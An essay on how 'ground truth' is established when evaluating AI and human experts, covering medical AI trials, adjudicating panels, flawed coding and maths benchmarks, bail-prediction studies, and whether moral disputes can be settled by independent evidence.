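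In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's estimates of each patient's risk. Doctors had tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and the records showed that these tests seldom led to useful treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked at what later happened to the patients whom doctors had not tested. Those with high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems, and some died.

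The doctors might still have had good reasons not to test these people. They could see how a patient looked and behaved, which the algorithm could not, and some patients may have been too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts. Some emergency teams test more readily than others, and which team is working when a patient arrives is largely luck. Patients on different shifts should therefore be similar in all the ways the records omit, so a difference in their health afterwards is probably due to the testing. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on shifts that tested more. This is good evidence that doctors tested too few people in the high-risk group, though it does not show which of them should have been tested.

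A more direct solution is to test people whom doctors would normally have sent home. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of people whose mammograms radiologists had called normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They were randomly assigned to get an additional MRI scan or no additional scan. The scans can reveal cancers that ordinary screening would have missed, and the group without scans shows how often such people develop cancer. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study of 10,889 women, routine screening led to 106 cancer diagnoses, and AI support led to another 11 that the usual process had missed. Those 11 cancers were confirmed without waiting for symptoms.

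### Electrocardiograms and blocked arteries

Selective labels also affect research on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When doctors suspect a heart attack, they check whether a section of the trace called the ST segment is raised. A raised segment suggests that a coronary artery is completely blocked and the patient needs emergency treatment. But the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that among heart attack patients whom doctors classify as not having a raised ST segment, between a quarter and a third turn out to have a blocked artery.

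Doctors can see the blockage by angiography, which means injecting dye into the arteries and taking X-rays. The same review describes how Al-Zaiti and colleagues trained models on ECGs from 4,026 patients with chest pain. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model or a clinician ranks a randomly chosen patient with a blockage above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.91 and clinicians 0.79. At two other sites, the model scored 0.87 and clinicians 0.80. Clinicians decided which patients counted as having a blockage and used angiography to confirm it, so the reference standard combined expert judgment with direct evidence.

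Angiography also lets researchers train models without relying on the ST rule. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* paired 540,372 emergency ECGs with what doctors found in the arteries. Its model could learn any pattern that goes with a blockage, including patterns missing from the textbooks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes an international evaluation in which another model detected about 81% of the blockages that angiography showed, while the ST criteria detected about 33%.

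That comparison is with a rule, and a good cardiologist uses more than the rule. But cardiologists do miss blockages. In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a small Swiss study, one specialist identified 8 of the 13 patients with an artery at least 90% blocked, and recommended emergency treatment for 6 of the 20 patients without one. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* also mentions a test in which a model read difficult ECGs more accurately than emergency physicians and cardiologists. According to the review, that result does not show the model would do better in practice, because the researchers had selected the ECGs for their difficulty.

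*Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* includes only patients whose ECGs had already led doctors to call in the catheterization team for emergency treatment. Of these 2,523 patients, 133 turned out not to have had a heart attack, and the model would have correctly ruled out a blockage in about 106 of them. But it would also have ruled out a blockage in about 129 of the 2,076 patients who had a heart attack and whose responsible artery angiography could identify. The study could not count patients with blocked arteries for whom doctors never called the team, and a model might help those patients most.

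Angiography can also miss a blockage that was present during the ECG, because the clot may break up before the angiogram. The model in that study flagged 96.3% of heart attacks when little or no blood was passing through the artery, but 86.9% when the flow was normal.

### Randomized trials

Survival would be a worse test of a single ECG reading than angiography, because treatment affects survival. If a cardiologist correctly recognizes a blocked artery, a colleague opens it within the hour and the patient recovers, someone who looked only at the recovery might think the warning had been unnecessary. A model trained on such records could learn that patients with the clearest signs of danger are safe, because doctors treat them most urgently.

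Death rates can show whether a model's help saves lives if the doctors who receive it are chosen at random. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports such a trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan. In one group, a model estimated each patient's risk of death from their ECG and alerted the doctor when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about one death fewer for every 140 patients, and the margin of error only just excluded no effect.

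Counting deaths does not depend on anyone's opinion of the ECGs. But the trial tested the alerts together with everything the doctors did in response, so it cannot show how accurate the model's readings were. It also cannot identify the patients who survived because of an alert. Most patients in both groups would have lived anyway, and some died despite the alerts. The average effect is good evidence for using the system, but the trial could not show whether the model or a cardiologist was right if they disagreed about a particular alert.

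MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening, used interval cancers as its main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93).

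The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the method passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant, a stronger claim than the result supports. He also notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

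At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not the AI by itself. It shows that a health service can use a model to reduce the amount of reading, by 44% in this case, without a large increase in the cancers that screening misses.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The trial's other main result favors AI more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and in both groups screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It can rise because screening misses fewer cancers, but also because it finds cancers that would otherwise never have been detected.

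Some tumors grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Doctors call the discovery of such cancers overdiagnosis. A biopsy confirms that the tumor is cancer, so the model that flagged it counts as correct, but the patient goes through treatment they didn't need.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening in MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity with AI was therefore 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at the control group's rate of 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. The other third comes from the lower rate of interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

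AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The other 1.2 or so may be cancers that AI found earlier than the next screening round would have, or they may be overdiagnosed. The position paper favors the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An invasive cancer is more likely to become dangerous than one still confined to the milk ducts. But if some of the additional cancers were never going to grow, we would also expect those to be small and not to have spread.

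Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second radiologist with AI. The remaining radiologist and the AI together found 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, and missed 40 that the two had found. The researchers classed 215 of the 231 as higher-risk, but they counted every invasive cancer as higher-risk, including any that would have stayed small. All 231 were eventually found through symptoms or a later screening, though a later screening can also lead to overdiagnosis.

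Once a surgeon has removed a tumor, nobody can tell whether it would have become dangerous, so researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening* uses a British trial that offered annual screening to 53,890 women from the age of 40 and no screening to another 106,971. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened women should eventually have as many cancers as the screened women. Any lasting excess among the screened women is overdiagnosis. Researchers could make the same comparison in MASAI if they followed both groups through several more rounds, because two years is too short to tell an early diagnosis from an unnecessary one.

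### Language models and real patients

A model that reads mammograms answers one narrow question, and a biopsy can usually check the answer. Language models can suggest diagnoses for almost any patient from written notes, so it is harder to find a single test that can check all their suggestions.

Some researchers have checked models against the diagnosis that the patient eventually received. In the 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available when a patient arrived, the model included the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases. Two experienced doctors working from the same records did so in roughly half. Other doctors judged how close each answer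 was without knowing whether a person or the model had written it.

The eventual diagnosis is a better standard than the first doctor's opinion because it draws on scans, blood tests and how the illness developed. But it is more reliable for some patients than for others. If a scan shows a blood clot in the lung, the diagnosis hardly depends on anyone's opinion. But when a doctor attributes chest pain to anxiety because the tests found nothing, the final diagnosis is another doctor's judgment, and a model that disagrees may be right. The doctors in the comparison had only written records and could not examine or question the patient, which is a large part of emergency doctors' work.

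In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the researchers asked patients how they were, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

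The two findings are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician gets the diagnosis wrong, so their recovery is weak evidence of who was right. The reviewers could detect errors that did no lasting harm, but they were doctors judging other doctors' notes and may miss the same errors that other doctors miss. To learn from patients' health whether the tool prevents serious mistakes, researchers would need to study far more visits, or patients ill enough that a wrong diagnosis would usually affect their health.

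## Second looks by experts: adjudication panels and corrected answer keys

When no outcome can settle a disagreement, or nobody has waited for one, researchers often ask experts to look at the case again. These experts may have more time or information than the first labelers, or a chance to argue with one another. Their conclusion is still a human judgment, but they sometimes find evidence that anyone can check.

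### How a panel overruled its own vote

In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a model that detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. Their reference standard was a majority vote among doctors. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues examined the effect of replacing the vote with adjudication.

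Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images separately, then discussed every image on which their grades differed until they reached a consensus. The consensus differed from the majority vote of their separate grades on 113 images, about 6%, and was more severe on 97 of those. The panel agreed that 125 images showed mild disease, but the majority had seen no disease in 58 of them. The panel graded another 210 images moderate or worse, and the majority had graded 25 of these below moderate.

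A majority vote discards a sign that only one specialist noticed. The microaneurysm, an early sign of the disease, is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. Suppose each of three specialists independently has a 40% chance of noticing a faint one. At least two will notice it 35% of the time, and at least one will 78% of the time. If whoever notices it can point it out to the others, the panel will find it more than twice as often as a vote would. In the other 22% of cases, all three miss it and agree that the eye is healthy, so they never discuss the image.

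Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel grade the same images. A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the panel. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these disagreements. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease. The same dust spot turns up in many photographs, so people who review them together can learn to recognize it.

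Other disagreements were about where one grade ends and the next begins. The specialists found that the official definitions did not settle whether some images showed moderate or severe disease, and they resolved many of these cases by agreeing on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. The added precision made the grades more consistent, but the ophthalmologists had not helped to refine the definitions, so some of their "errors" may only mean that they drew the line between grades somewhere else.

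### How the scores changed

The new reference standard changed the models' measured scores. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease above one without it.

| Model | Graded against the majority vote | Graded against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of the 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same model with more detailed images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
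| Krause and colleagues' final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The difference was clearer when the models also had to detect mild disease. Using larger, more detailed images improved the score by only about 1% when the models were scored against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they were scored against the consensus. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the smaller images and about seven in the larger ones. A model that could detect microaneurysms in the larger images would have been marked wrong whenever most of the specialists had missed them. Scoring against the vote therefore probably hid most of a real improvement.

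The specialists' scores also depended on the reference standard. Measured against the consensus, each specialist found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases. In each of the 25 cases that the majority vote missed, at least two of the three had graded the image too low, and those grades would have counted as correct if the vote had been the standard. Even the consensus is biased in the specialists' favor, because they helped to produce it.

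The final model flagged 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with about 75% for each ophthalmologist. But it flagged 7.7% of the other images, while the ophthalmologists flagged 0.9% to 2.5%. Krause and colleagues concluded that the model was about as good as an individual doctor. They had also used consensus grades for a separate set of 3,737 images to choose the model's settings, so it could have learned the stricter conventions that the ophthalmologists had not seen.

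The panel looked at the same photographs as everyone else. This matters most for diabetic macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina that usually requires a three-dimensional view or a scan to diagnose. The specialists had to judge it from fatty deposits that often accompany it, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong about the swelling.

### When the reference standard is an opinion

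A microaneurysm is either in the eye or not, so a specialist who misses one has made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to establish in diagnosing early cancer, because pathologists disagree about it. Adamson and Welch, a dermatologist and a health researcher, argue that machine learning cannot resolve these disagreements, because the models learn from pathologists' verdicts. In an article that Health Imaging quotes, they predicted that the models' diagnoses would be more consistent than people's but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

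Their argument depends on what a patient is supposed to learn from a diagnosis. Healthcare IT News quotes their definition of cancer as a tumor "destined to cause symptoms". Diagnosing cancer in this sense means predicting what the tumor will do, but a slide shows the tissue at only one moment. Pathologists could agree about every slide without knowing which tumors would have stayed harmless.

As with overdiagnosis in screening, once the tumor is removed, nobody can observe what it would have done, so another panel of pathologists cannot settle the question. Adjudication could even discard useful information by replacing a split vote with a single verdict. Adamson and Welch suggest that patients should be more hopeful when pathologists disagree about whether they have cancer than when all of them think it is obvious. They would train models to recognize a third category, between cancer and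 not cancer.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools that had learned from expert opinion and that it was considering buying or adopting. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers observed 23 managers, most of them practicing radiologists, who were evaluating the tools. The tools measured brain tumors, estimated children's bone age, looked for breast cancer on mammograms and on ultrasound, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five had high reported accuracy, and the managers checked the labelers' qualifications. When the managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own patients, none met expectations.

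The hospital's trials also relied largely on opinion. For bone age, the managers averaged the estimates of two senior radiologists. For brain tumors, they used one senior neuroradiologist's outlines. For most of the breast cases, the standard was one radiologist's judgment, with biopsy results or three months of follow-up where available. Three months is far too short to find most cancers that a radiologist missed.

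A poor result in such a trial may mean that the tool is bad or that two groups of experts use different standards. One manager wondered whether the bone-age tool had learned a different method from the one the hospital taught. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. The brain tumor tool's mistakes were easier to recognize. For example, one of its outlines included half the scalp, which is wrong under any standard.

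Better evidence was available for some of the tools. A biopsy can check a suspected breast cancer, and a CT scan can check many findings on a chest X-ray. Lebovitz and colleagues report that further tests could add little certainty about bone age or the outline of a brain tumor. The managers realized that the tools' "ground truth" was uncertain, and that radiologists cope with this uncertainty by using far more information than the tools received.

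The term "ground truth" probably made the problem harder to notice. According to *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, one definition of the term in remote sensing is information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from data collected from a distance. A radiologist's reading of a scan is closer to interpretation than to measurement.

### Tests that rejected working programs

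In programming, running the code may not settle whether an answer is correct. In SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, a model reads a description of a real software problem and changes the program to fix it. The change counts as correct if it passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. People wrote those tests for one particular solution, so others that work equally well may fail.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of SWE-bench, in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that many of the original tests were too specific and many problem descriptions too vague. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

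OpenAI began the next review because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was responsible. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had not mentioned.

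The Decoder applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only the problems that were difficult for its model. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. The 362 problems OpenAI did not audit may include more.

One faulty problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function by the name the original programmer had given it, `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the description. A correct solution that used another name would fail with an import error. Anyone can run the tests, see the error and confirm that the name is missing from the description. It can be harder to decide whether a vague description implies a particular feature, and OpenAI relied on the engineers' judgment for that.

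Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024. To notice a fault like the one above, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject, and three people working separately can all fail to do so. By 2026, models had made many failed attempts, and some of these were correct solutions that the tests had rejected. OpenAI reports that on another problem, about a mathematical function, models often made the change described but failed because the tests also covered two other bugs.

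GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one problem required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this option had been added around that version of the software. The model had apparently learned about the published solution during training. A high score on faulty tests can therefore be a sign that a model has seen the answers, just as a model that agrees with wrong labels may have learned them.

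### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organization Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, often a whole number, and a computer compares that answer with the answer key. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites Epoch AI's original estimate that 7% of the problems contained errors.

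The real figure was about six times higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The next month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

Models therefore helped to find the errors, but Epoch does not explain in its notices whether disputed answers from models prompted the review or how people confirmed each correction. In mathematics, reviewers could derive the answer again by a different method or, for some problems, compute it directly. Either check would be independent of the original author's mistake. Simply agreeing with a model's objection would not be an independent check, and if the objection were wrong, it would raise the scores of any model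 that makes the same mistake.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all models scored higher after the answer key was corrected, while their ranking stayed similar. We would expect this if the old key had often marked correct answers wrong. Some problems that had seemed too hard for the models probably had wrong answers in the key.

### When a second look is independent

Reviewers usually start with the cases where someone disagrees. The eye specialists discussed only images they had graded differently, and OpenAI audited only problems that its model kept failing. This saves a lot of work but misses shared errors.

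The avocado example shows how much this can matter. The 92% model disagreed with the labels on 206 of the 1,000 fruit. If perfect reviewers check only those, they will correct 138 labels and miss the 12 wrong labels that the model matched. The model will then score 93.2%, close to its true accuracy. But a model that copies all 150 of the labelers' mistakes and adds 206 of its own also disagrees with the labels on 206 fruit. The reviewers will find the label right every time, so the model's score will stay at 79.4%, although it is right about only 64.4% of the fruit.

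Reviewing only the cases where the model and the answer key disagree can raise the model's score but not lower it. Correcting a label may turn a failure into a success, but nobody checks whether any successes were really failures. OpenAI's audit looked for tests that reject good programs, but a benchmark can also contain tests that accept bad ones. Reviewers can detect both kinds of error by including a random sample of the cases where the model and the key agree.

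It also helps if the reviewers don't know which answer came from the model and which from the original expert, because they may otherwise defer to whichever they trust more. Discussion has a similar risk, because a confident specialist can persuade two colleagues to abandon a correct grade. The eye panel lowered 16 of its majority grades, and no one can tell from the photographs alone whether it was right each time.

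New evidence is a better safeguard than new reviewers. A scan of the retina can reveal swelling that every specialist missed in the photograph, and an import error occurs no matter who runs the test. Where no such evidence exists, a second panel that has had no contact with the first can at least show how much the verdict depends on who the panelists are. Krause and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison. But two panels may agree because their members had the same training.

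## What allows a ground truth to settle a dispute

Two players who disagree about a five-piece endgame can settle it by looking up the position in a tablebase, but a radiologist who disagrees with a panel of colleagues is unlikely to be convinced by hearing their verdict again. Six questions help explain the difference.

1. Is the evidence independent of the disputed judgment? It is if someone can collect it without making the kind of judgment that the two sides disagree about.
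2. Did both sides accept it beforehand? Someone who agreed to a test before knowing the result has less excuse for rejecting it afterwards.
3. Does it decide single cases, or only averages over many?
4. How long does it take?
5. Is the result of the rejected option visible? People often see what followed from their choice, but not what would have followed from the alternative.
6. What prior choice of goal does it contain? Any test measures success at something, and somebody has to decide what.

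The table applies these questions to the kinds of evidence that people have used in chess, Go and medicine.

| Kind of evidence | Independent? | Accepted beforehand? | Decides single cases? | Time needed | Rejected option visible? | Goal it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive proof | Yes | Yes, with the rules | Yes, every position | Seconds, once someone has built the table | Yes, for every move | Winning under the rules |
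| Match result | Yes | Yes, if both sides agree on the conditions | The game, but not the move | Hours for a game, thousands of games for a move | Only by replaying the position | Winning under the rules |
| Physical finding | Mostly, though someone has to interpret it | Usually | Yes | Hours to weeks | Only if doctors also test people they would normally send home | Finding disease, harmful or not |
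| Patient's report | Yes | Not always | Yes, about how the patient feels | Minutes | No | Relieving what the patient feels |
| Later illness or death | Mostly, though treatment affects it | Usually | It shows what happened, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it | Months to years | No | Staying well and alive |
| Trial average | Yes, if the outcome is | Yes, if researchers fix the outcome in advance | No | Months to years | Yes, for groups | Whatever outcome the researchers chose |
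| Expert panel | No | Only if both sides trust the panel | Yes | Hours to weeks | No | Whatever the panel's definitions reflect |

### How much each weakness matters

Lack of independence is the most serious weakness. A slow test can still settle a question if people are willing to wait, and an average result can settle whether a hospital should buy a system. But a panel that shares the mistake it is supposed to detect will repeat it, even with more time or more cases. A panel's judgment is therefore a reference standard rather than a ground truth, unless its members find something that others can check.

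Asking people is the right way to settle a question about people's judgments. *LLM verification* (2025), an essay on how language models change the checking of people's work, separates properties for which human judgment is the ground truth from those for which the ground truth is in the world. A survey of readers can settle whether most of them find a joke funny, but surveying radiologists can't settle whether a patient has cancer.

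Medical evidence is often only partly independent of doctors' judgment. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* notes that most ratings by clinicians involve some judgment or interpretation, and that clinicians cannot directly assess symptoms known only to the patient, such as pain intensity. A patient's report doesn't depend on the doctor's judgment, but a doctor may not accept it as evidence about the point in dispute. A radiologist who graded a painful knee as healthy can reply that she was grading damage to the joint, not pain.

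Agreeing on the terms of a test in advance helps prevent people from dismissing its result. When DeepMind first announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, chess programmers could dismiss the score because they considered the playing conditions unfair. The MASAI researchers fixed their margin in advance, so they could not adjust it to make the trial succeed.

Another problem is that evidence can be slow to arrive. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks AI can easily learn, gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. By then, conditions may have changed, as they had when the Google mammogram system needed a new threshold.

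### Success at a goal and the choice of goal

A tablebase can prove that a move wins, but winning matters only because the rules make it the aim of the game. *Article 1* of FIDE's laws of chess defines each player's objective as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A tablebase can't show that a player is wrong to prefer a beautiful loss to a dull win. If the rules counted stalemate as a win instead of a draw, a computer would prove different results for some endings, and those proofs would be just as valid as the current ones.

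Survival has a similar role in medicine because patients want to live. The FDA defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Tissue samples and scans are not outcomes by this definition, but doctors use them to predict outcomes. The prediction can fail, as when a biopsy correctly identifies a cancer that would never have harmed the patient.

The definition also leaves open how to weigh feeling, functioning and surviving against one another. If a drug adds three months of life and causes constant nausea, a trial can measure both effects, but somebody still has to decide whether the extra months are worth the nausea.

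People who think about checking answers often take the goal for granted. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one quickly, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and they can rank solutions from better to worse. It treats the first as a condition that a task either meets or fails. That is reasonable for Sudoku, but it excludes disputes between people who want different things.

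### What the bail study could and could not settle

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must often decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of what defendants would do if released.

The court records had selective labels, meaning they showed what defendants did before trial only if a judge had released them. In *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), researchers could easily calculate from the records that a new rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, but found it much harder to estimate how many of them would then miss their court dates.

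Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because courts had assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the defendants released by lenient judges show how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. But even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, reports that for these people the researchers ran simulations under different assumptions about what the judges might have noticed that was not in the records.

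In one simulation, releasing people according to the algorithm's predictions could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Anyone who wants less of both should prefer either result to the judges' decisions, without having to decide how many months in jail are as bad as one crime. The study is therefore good evidence that the judges' predictions could be improved, though it used simulations rather than a real-world trial.

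Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked these too and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. *Man and machine* warns that release decisions often involve more than risk, so a judge who jails a low-risk defendant has not necessarily made a bad prediction. It adds that the law required the judges in this study to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest, which makes it fairer to grade their decisions as predictions.

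But the study could not determine how the improvement should be used. One city might use the algorithm to reduce crime, and another might use it to jail fewer people. Each city can check its records to see whether it met its goal, but not whether the goal was right.

A simple calculation shows what is missing. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime within a month of release, *c* the harm of that crime, and *j* the harm of a month in jail. If these are the only harms that count, jailing the defendant for the month prevents more harm than it causes when

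*p* × *c* > *j*, or *c* / *j* > 1 / *p*.

Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* cites research on a widely used risk assessment tool in which people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of re-arrest for a violent offense within a month. If re-arrest is a fair measure of crime, a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offense. That would be justified only if the offense were more than 40 times as bad as a month in jail.

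Courts can estimate *p* from records, but they need another source for *c* / *j*. American constitutional law allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but it doesn't specify how to compare them. Stevenson and Mayson therefore asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault.

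For an aggravated assault, the median respondent's *c* / *j* is 1, far below the 40 that the tool's predictions would require. A more accurate algorithm could raise *p* for the people it selects, but even if a defendant were certain to commit an assault, a month in jail would prevent only as much harm as it caused. A legislator who thought an assault 100 times as bad as a month in jail would approve of jailing all 40 people. She and the median respondent could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whom to jail.

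The survey doesn't settle which of them is right, because it measures what people would choose for themselves. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the presumption of innocence forbids courts from giving a defendant's suffering less weight than a victim's, but they acknowledge a strong intuition that courts may do so. Others reject the calculation altogether because they think the state should never jail a responsible adult for a crime he has not yet committed.

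### When results change people's goals

This separation of goals from results may seem too neat, because players and doctors revise their goals when they see how things turn out. In Go, White receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate for moving second. The Japanese Go association raised komi from 5.5 to 6.5 points in 2002 because Black was winning 51.855% of games. In chess, FIDE has changed the fifty-move rule in response to newly discovered long wins. Doctors once had reason to count every cancer they found as a success, but evidence of overdiagnosis has made finding every cancer a less attractive goal. If people learn which goals are worth pursuing by seeing what happens when they pursue them, results can test goals as well as methods.

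In most of these cases, though, people were testing one goal against another they already had. Black's winning percentage was a reason to change the komi only because the association wanted both players to have an equal chance. Doctors looked for cancers to prevent suffering and death, so they could discover that finding harmless ones didn't help. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) clearly separates gathering evidence from judging it. AlphaZero played chess under nine altered sets of rules, including one without castling and one in which forcing stalemate counts as a win. Its games showed what play under each set of rules would be like, and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, then assessed each variant.

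Some revisions change the goal itself. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer wants to live as long as possible. After two months of harsh treatment, she decides she would rather have less time and spend it at home. She had known the treatment would be unpleasant, but now she knows what it is like, and her new preference may well be better informed. Experience has changed how much she values a longer life, as the objection claims it can. But another patient could go through the same treatment, with the same results, and ask for more of it. Their medical records would not show that either of them has the wrong goal.

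In their survey, Stevenson and Mayson found little sign that experience had changed the weights. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave answers quite similar to everyone else's. This is weak evidence, because the survey compared different people rather than the same people before and after the experience.

Results can therefore give people good reasons to reconsider a goal, and a goal that people still hold after seeing its results is better supported than one nobody has tried. But results don't determine what should replace a rejected goal, and they can't settle a dispute between people who know the same facts but weigh them differently. Chess players and doctors can usually avoid that kind of dispute, because nearly all players want to win and nearly all patients want to live. In moral disputes, people often disagree about the goal itself.

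### What a moral equivalent would have to provide

A moral equivalent would not need to match a tablebase on every point, since medicine has settled many disputes with slower and less complete evidence. To settle a dispute about whether an act was wrong, it would have to provide:

- evidence that someone can collect without making a moral judgment of the kind in dispute;
- a reason for both sides to accept the test before they know the result;
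- a verdict on the particular act, or on acts of that kind if the dispute is about a general rule;
- an answer soon enough for people to use it;
- some way to find out what would have happened if the person had acted differently;
- a goal that both sides already share, or a way to choose between their goals that does not assume one side is right.

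## The argument that ethics has no independent check

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Goldman's influential answer in *Experts* (2001) relies mainly on checking what experts have said against what later happened. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can do this in ethics.

### How a layperson can identify an expert

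Goldman asks how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
2. the number of other experts who agree with each;
3. other experts' opinions of the two, including degrees and other credentials;
4. signs of bias, such as a financial interest;
5. their track records.

The first four have obvious weaknesses. A layperson may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, but a practiced debater can give the same impression. A large number of supporters means little if they all repeat what one guru told them. Credentials come from other experts, so a layperson first needs a reason to trust those experts. An expert with no financial interest can still be wrong, although such interests can signal bias. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer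 drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

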